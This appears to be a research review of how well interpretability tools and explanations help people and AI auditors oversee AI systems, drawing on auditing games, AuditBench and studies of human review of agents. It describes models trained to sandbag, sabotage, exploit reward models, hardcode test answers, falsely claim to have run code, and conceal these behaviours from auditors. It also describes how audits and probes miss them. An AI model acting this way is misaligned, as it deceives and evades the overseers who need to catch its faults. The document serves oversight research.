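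Researchers must choose the range before they see the data, or they could pick one wide enough to contain their result. When they have no theoretical or practical basis for a threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, that would be an SMD of about 0.41. This is a poor rule for oversight tools, because researchers running a small trial could dismiss a gain of three points as negligible.

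### What the explanation could have added

An equivalence test can show that an effect is small but not why. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo and colleagues, defines three quantities for investigating the reason, partly before a trial begins.

The theoretic value is the difference Δ = R_X − R_∅ introduced earlier. It is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain by telling cases apart, so it depends on the task and is the same for every explanation.

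The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's decisions do not already capture:

Δ_comp = R_X − R_A.

A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, Z. R_A is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only those decisions, and R_AZ is the score of one who sees both the decisions and the explanation. Researchers can also test a particular explanation by calculating R_AZ − R_A.

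The behavioral value is the gain people actually achieve,

Δ_beh = B_with − B_without,

where B is their average score with or without the explanation. This is the ordinary result of a randomized experiment.

Suppose 30 of 100 code changes are faulty.

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Someone who approves everything (R_∅) | 70 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees only the reviewers' unaided decisions (R_A) | 80 |
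| Ideal decision-maker who sees those decisions and the panel (R_AZ) | 88 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees everything in the code (R_X) | 95 |
| Real reviewers without the panel | 80 |
| Real reviewers with the panel | 82 |

The theoretic value is 25 points, and reviewers deciding on their own miss 15 of them. The panel has enough information to add eight points, but reviewers gained only two. The company should therefore try to improve the display or train the reviewers. If R_AZ had also been 80, the labels would have contained nothing new, and the panel could have helped only by prompting reviewers to look at the code again.

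Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room to improve. Heatmaps of important words raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar examples raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy by 7 (3 to 10).

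Random highlights contain no evidence about whether a review is fake, so they probably helped by making people accept the AI's answer more often. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the AI outperformed the participants by so much that they would have done better by always following it. Most of the real heatmaps' apparent benefit may therefore have come from greater compliance. If so, the same heatmaps could do harm with a less accurate AI.

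The second study, by Bansal and colleagues, asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. It tested four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts. The effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one, and no 95% interval extended above two points. If two points is the smallest gain worth having, this is evidence of no useful benefit. The likely reason is that most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have discovered this beforehand by collecting decisions from a small group that saw no explanations.

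The method depends on a good estimate of the ideal score. If every case in the data is unique, an ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer, so the researchers group similar cases together. The estimate may still be too high. Their figures for the hotel reviews imply that an ideal reader would identify almost every fake, which seems optimistic. An estimate that is too high would make people appear to have missed information that the data did not contain.

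### Information that people do not use

Guo and colleagues also tried their method on an interpretability tool. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. The task was to judge from a prompt and a model's response whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Some judgments also drew on labels for up to five sparse autoencoder features. With three labels, an ideal decision-maker would have achieved about 96% of the possible gain. But accuracy actually rose by only two percentage points with three labels and four (3 to 5) with five.

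Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human reviewers as the judge in this test. The test shows that a sparse autoencoder can supply useful information that a judge fails to use, but human reviewers might use more or less of it.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, distinguish four points at which a person can lose such information. People may start with a wrong idea of how common faults are, misread the display, change their beliefs too much or too little, or choose an action that does not fit their beliefs. A reviewer who misunderstands the label "skipping a check" needs a clearer label, but a reviewer who understands it, thinks the change is probably faulty and still approves it to meet a deadline needs different incentives. Asking reviewers how likely each change is to be faulty, as well as whether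 they would approve it, would help distinguish these cases.

A better display can sometimes produce a gain where an ordinary explanation did not. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers labelled two of the six facts about each house only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people could not interpret them. One version of the AI could use both of these facts.

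People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only that version's estimate, and by 5.88 points when they also saw how much each fact contributed to the estimate, as calculated with SHAP. When the display also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates, the error fell by 6.94 points (6.50 to 7.38).

The extra gain of about one point is modest, and the researchers had deliberately created the gap in people's knowledge. Highlighting also seems to have made a second AI less helpful when that AI could not use the two disguised facts. For the second AI, the error fell by 5.31 points with highlighting, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays. This suggests that highlights help only when the AI has important information that people lack.

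### When losses cancel gains

Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations on questions from the American law school admission test. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant change overall. The researchers suspected that people were relying on the AI too much.

The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues tests this idea by splitting people's losses into two parts. Let R be the best attainable score from choosing between one's own answer and the AI's, and let B be people's actual score. R_m is the best attainable score for someone who accepts the AI's answer as often as those people did, but chooses the cases perfectly. Then

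R − B = (R − R_m) + (R_m − B).

The loss from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely is R − R_m, and the loss from accepting it in the wrong cases is R_m − B.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 20 code changes, and the AI is right about 12 of them. If the reviewer accepts the AI's answer in 12 cases chosen at random, they accept it as often as it is right but make only about 10 correct decisions out of 20. All the errors come from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases, so advising the reviewer to trust the AI less would not solve the problem.

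The law school results followed a similar pattern. People accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of their loss, most of which came from accepting the wrong ones. The main calculation exaggerates that loss because it assumes an ideal decision-maker with near-perfect knowledge of each case, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. People therefore needed an explanation that helped them recognise the AI's mistakes, since one that made them generally more suspicious would have done little good.

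### When it is reasonable to follow wrong advice

Accepting wrong output is not always a mistake in judgment. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the overseer has no way to identify the other 5%, the best policy may be to accept everything. Measured only on the cases where the AI is wrong, that policy would count as complete overreliance. To show that an explanation makes people trust an AI too much, researchers need a standard for how much trust is reasonable.

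In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared decisions people made with a black-box model and with interpretable models. They controlled for people's prior beliefs and counted only reliance beyond what the available information justified. Even by this stricter standard, interpretable models could lead to overreliance. The amount of overreliance varied among models they considered equally interpretable.

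People can respond differently to the same model depending on how it is displayed. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model either as logical rules or as a points score. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using non-whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules. A null result for one version of a tool may therefore not apply to another version that presents the same information differently.

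Many experiments give participants too little information for anyone to say how much it would have been reasonable to rely on the AI. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 used tasks with answers that could be scored, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best response in at least one condition. In 25, the researchers judged decisions by a different standard from the one they used to pay participants.

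Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is delayed, it is correct about 31% of the time (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). Following the prediction would be sensible in the first case but usually not in the second. Researchers who don't tell participants which case applies can't fairly call them irrational for guessing wrong.

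Participants could learn how common delays are if they were told the right answer after each decision. But Berger and colleagues cite a review in which only six of 124 studies gave this feedback. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that long series of tasks may also make participants complacent in a way that many real jobs would not.

These objections cast more doubt on claims about why explanations failed than on the finding that they failed. If researchers randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, the difference in accuracy is still a fair estimate of the explanation's effect in that experiment. But unclear instructions may make a null result more likely, because people who guess at different goals will have more varied scores, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

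Overseers often lack this information at work too. A code reviewer seldom knows what share of changes is faulty, so an experiment may be more realistic if researchers don't tell reviewers the share. Such an experiment can show how reviewers behave without that information, but not that they used the panel irrationally. To test that, researchers could give reviewers a sample of past changes with known outcomes, tell them the penalty for each kind of mistake, and score their decisions using those penalties.

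## Tests of interpretability tools with AI agents as auditors

An auditor tries to find out how a model tends to behave, ideally before a company relies on it. Researchers compare auditors' tools using an auditing game. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour they chose tries to identify it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score the attempt.

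Tests with AI agents as auditors measure an interpretability tool by its uplift, which is how much the tool raises the auditor's success rate. If an auditor succeeds in 40 of 100 audits by chatting with the model, and in 50 of 100 when it also has a list of the model's internal features, the list has an uplift of 10 percentage points.

### Why researchers use AI agents

Testing interpretability tools with human auditors is slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. An AI agent can repeat the same audit hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

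An AI company's agent won 13% of the time at a game that human research teams had played earlier. The success rate rose to 42% when the company's researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The researchers describe interpretability tools and a search of the training data as key to winning. They had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other games.

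These experiments measure how well AI agents use a tool, which may differ from how well people would. Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. The experiments could overstate or understate how much a tool would help people. A long list of feature labels may help an agent more than a person, because the agent can read thousands of them without getting tired. But an agent may also need the list less, because it can try far more questions in an hour than a person can.

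In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Twelve tools on 56 models

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some withhold information from users who might harm animals, for example, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger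 method. They report that models taught from documents admitted it in response to about half of the test prompts before this training, and about 2% after the stronger method.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another model judged at least one of them correct. Each configuration had 16 runs per audited model, for a total of 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 overall.

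Some of the tools use the model's internals. A sparse autoencoder supplies features like those in the code-review panel. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. The logit lens translates activity partway through a model into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, such as one associated with honesty, to change how the model answers.

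| Added to chat | Uses internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing the openings | No | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with another model setting the scene | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with another model's help | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by a separate testing program, Petri | No | 30.9% |
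| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tool, which had the model continue pieces of raw text instead of answering a user, raised the agent's score by 22.5 points. Honesty steering lowered the score by 13.2 points.

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles and another form of steering helped more, but mostly on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On these models, the five tools that use model internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, success was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points.

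A tool could still make a large difference on an individual model. One of the easier models gave sceptical responses about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

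The comparison was somewhat unfair to the interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle always gave the agent results from the same 50 generic prompts. The three best tools could create up to 100 new scenarios on any subject the agent suggested. A behaviour that appears only when an Anthropic researcher is talking may leave no trace in the model's response to generic prompts, and no tool that uses the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

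The experiment also provides less evidence about behaviours it did not include than the number of audits suggests. It tested only 14 behaviours, and the 16 runs on one model are not independent, just as patients of the same doctor are not.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to a model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The quality of the evidence in a tool's output is therefore another surrogate endpoint that can improve while the outcome does not. The researchers suggest three causes for the gap.

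Agents often did not use the tool, as clinicians often ignored decision support. Agents given the plain version of text completion, without another model to write the openings, did not try it in two thirds of runs. On behaviours that agents found reliably with the assisted version, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Both versions get the same kind of information from the audited model, so most of the benefit came from making the tool easier to use well.

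Misleading output also drew agents away from better lines of inquiry. With honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating those faults. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation.

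Even when agents read the right evidence, they could miss its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A judge that already knows about the cheating can easily see the connection, but an auditor has to think of cheating among many other possibilities.

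Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak auditor, so a more capable agent might do better on all three. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The next experiment used much stronger models and still showed no benefit.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that models picked up in ordinary training. They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for anything unexpected. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and wrote that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11.

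An investigating agent looked for the cause by editing the prompt and sampling new answers. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims that fell in between. The labels therefore did not depend on whether the investigator's explanation was right. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

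Another AI model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. This is a form of simulatability applied to edited prompts. In some conditions, the predictor could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the model's activity at a chosen point in the text.

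The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
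| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools significantly lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't help Opus when the claims were about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more or fewer tool calls made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this result.

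The tools did influence the predictors. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most changes were toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The losses roughly cancelled the gains, which is one of the reasons described earlier for a null result.

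The tools also gave the predictor little information that it could not get from the conversation. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims and found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for three of them (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these clues to the prediction based on the conversation raised the prediction's score by only 0.001.

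Without a stated cause, the predictor had to guess, and an interpretability tool could make it guess wrong. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the streamer xqc, whom the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of another of its tools. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma's activity at that point as coming up with famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

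### How far the result extends

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can use the model can answer these questions without a tool, by running the edited prompt. Their test stands in for harder questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. A tool that fails on the easier questions may still help with the harder ones, but its developers would need other evidence that it does.

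The predictors could read the model's activity but not change it, since changing it would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore doesn't cover steering or similar methods. It also doesn't cover tools that trace a model's computation instead of describing its activity. Better versions of the same three tools might succeed. No one knows the highest attainable score, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

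Steering a model by changing its activity may not help much. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier using a model's activity separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the best steering method corrected only 24% of the dangerous cases the model had missed. The experiment did not test whether steering helps find hidden behaviours.

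Another objection is that interpretability tools are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which named the same cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The sample was small, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. But if auditors can usually think of the right explanation unaided, a useful tool has to help them recognise it.

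### A tool that measures influence

A tool might do better if it measured what influenced a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted 90 others. In most conditions, the agent also received a tool's output automatically, so it could not fail to run the tool.

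The researchers also controlled how the models explained their own rules. Some models gave a true explanation, some gave none, and some gave a confident but false one. This matters because a tool can appear to reveal a hidden rule that the auditor could have learned just as well by asking the model. The researchers prove that a tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decisions, beyond the decisions already seen and the model's own explanation.

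| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | Truthful models | Models with no explanation | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the model's decision. It was the best tool when the model's own explanation was missing or false, with an uplift of about four or five points. A truthful explanation from the model worked better than any tool.

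Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem in natural behaviours, where the tools described the topic of a conversation but did not identify what caused the answer. On the code-review panel, an active "password check" feature might therefore show only that the code concerns passwords.

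### Whether planted behaviours flatter the tools

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why earlier auditing games gave more encouraging results. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave signs that look out of place. For example, if a model is trained to hide a word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active as the model starts to answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out.

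Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of training a habit into a model affects whether an auditor finds it. They gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% when the researchers taught the habit to a different model using only the first model's answers, and 10.8% when they mixed the habit into a stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

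Most of the tools' best results also came from comparing a model with a copy that lacked the habit. Auditors of commercial models rarely have such a copy, because nobody knows which earlier version, if any, lacked the habit.

Planted behaviours can also make tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used for the *Pando* models had damaged their general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the *Pando* results may somewhat understate how useful the logit lens is. In a separate test with 163 medical models, all three of their interpretability tools helped an AI auditor find a planted racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding an age bias.

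Planted behaviours probably make these tools look more useful than they would be in a real audit. The size of this effect is unknown, because the experiment on natural behaviours also used a different task. Its predictors judged a proposed cause, whereas auditors in the games had to discover an unknown behaviour. A fairer test would use the same task for planted and natural behaviours. The bias can't explain the weak results in *AuditBench*, where every behaviour was planted and the interpretability tools still performed much worse than the best alternatives.

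A newer method has found both kinds of behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small part of the model change. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour learns it more easily. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from an ordinary one.

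The method also worked on a naturally occurring fault in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the behaviour reached 64% of its level after full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in this model. Auditors have to suspect a behaviour to test for it, but they don't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so how much it helps auditors is unknown.

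## Experiments with people overseeing language models and AI agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Four teams of researchers then played an auditing game, in which they investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, so they could study its internal activity, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

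The teams that could use sparse autoencoders also had the training data, which may have been enough on its own, so their success can't be confidently attributed to the autoencoders. Even the comparison between full access and prompts alone is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. Researchers would need about 55 teams with a tool and 55 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 75%.

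A single team of three or four people did much worse at a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding one's true abilities during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. Two were, and the other three were harmless, though some behaved oddly enough to look suspicious.

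In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which can reveal hidden abilities, and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

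The probes had correctly indicated deception in Cedar, one of the sandbagging models. But after the first phase, the team estimated only a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and named it the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues report that the team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had trusted the probes. This mistake was the reverse of automation bias, but the team had reasons for doubt. The probes also raised false alarms over harmless habits, such as frequent double negatives, and were hard to interpret and validate.

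Training the models changed three of the team's verdicts. The team became suspicious of Cedar, a sandbagger, and less suspicious of a harmless model, but it also lowered its estimate for the other sandbagger from 93% to 49%. There was no comparison team without probes, so the game can't show how much the probes helped or hurt.

### Reviewing what an agent did

Most overseers don't have days to investigate a model. They get a finished piece of work and perhaps a trace, a record of the agent's steps and its stated reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

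In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a youth price it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

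The second study tested three ways to summarize a finished trace. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. Participants' comments suggest that focusing on the agent's process also made wrong answers harder to recognise. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process.

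For the third study, the researchers built an interface that showed the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers report.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
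|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The whole gain in accuracy came from their accepting two more right answers, and it could easily be due to chance (SMD 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). The sample was also too small to rule out a large improvement.

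The time saved is also uncertain (SMD −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12). The rise in confidence among people who missed an error was larger (0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). However, the calculation appears to treat the 22 missed errors as coming from 22 different people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside requirements the agent had supposedly met. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if that account was wrong. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

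### Confidence in code with a silent fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people oversee a coding agent whose work, like the login fix, can pass its tests and still be wrong. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the required checks in two, and had a silent fault in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed those checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

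The researchers distinguish three aspects of oversight that other studies often treat as one.

| Aspect | Meaning | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How well people think they checked the work | Ratings of their confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural oversight | What they did to check it | Reading code, running their own tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective oversight | Whether the checking worked | Whether they resolved the planted fault |

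Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so a company would learn very little about whether its reviewers had resolved a fault by asking how sure they were.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants resolved the fault and 3.49 when they didn't. They were useful mainly for comparing one person's work on different tasks, because people who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not generally check more. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of that difference may be time spent fixing the code.

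Participants usually checked the agent's work, but the checks often didn't help. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

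In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task's requirements, and in five they tested a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five they produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. A panel of internal features could help with the first 34 if its labels led reviewers to the right requirement. It would probably help less with the other nine, where reviewers already had the evidence.

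Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They saw their results between rounds, so the gain fits the idea that overseers need feedback. But practice could also explain it, because the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. Participants' confidence did not predict their success any better in the second round.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Success also depended heavily on the fault, with participants resolving 8% of the faults in one task and 75% in another.

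### How developers oversee agents at work

Reviewers in laboratory experiments have a task description and no other work to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents in their jobs. The developers did much of this work before the agent wrote anything. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, then agreed a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked and did most of their checking at the end.

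At that stage, developers relied on shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, and many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed changes for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. But another, who worked on a large existing system, reported reading and approving every line.

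Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a workload that makes complete review impractical. This explanation is persuasive, but the silent faults in the previous experiment show that relying on passing tests can leave errors unnoticed. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, 12 of the developers worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who delegate longer jobs may have to watch more closely or take more shortcuts.

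The interviews suggest that an explanation tool would have to compete with developers' time-saving habits. If developers seldom watch an agent at work, they probably wouldn't read a live display of its internal features. A panel that appears at the final review is more likely to be read, but a reviewer who has just seen every test pass may not open it.

Repeated approvals could make this worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, much as clinicians do with alerts. They add that careless approvals could be used in training and reinforce poor oversight. They argue from earlier research and report no new measurements. The colonoscopy studies give reason for caution about their broader claim that using AI weakens the skills an overseer needs.

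### More findings, or better ones

Other AI models can also help an overseer look for faults. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as invented product details or unsafe recommendations. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half had the help first. One AI tool suggested messages to send to the assistant, another flagged possible failures in its replies, and a third drafted the student's report.

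| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Average share of each student's messages that exposed a failure | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
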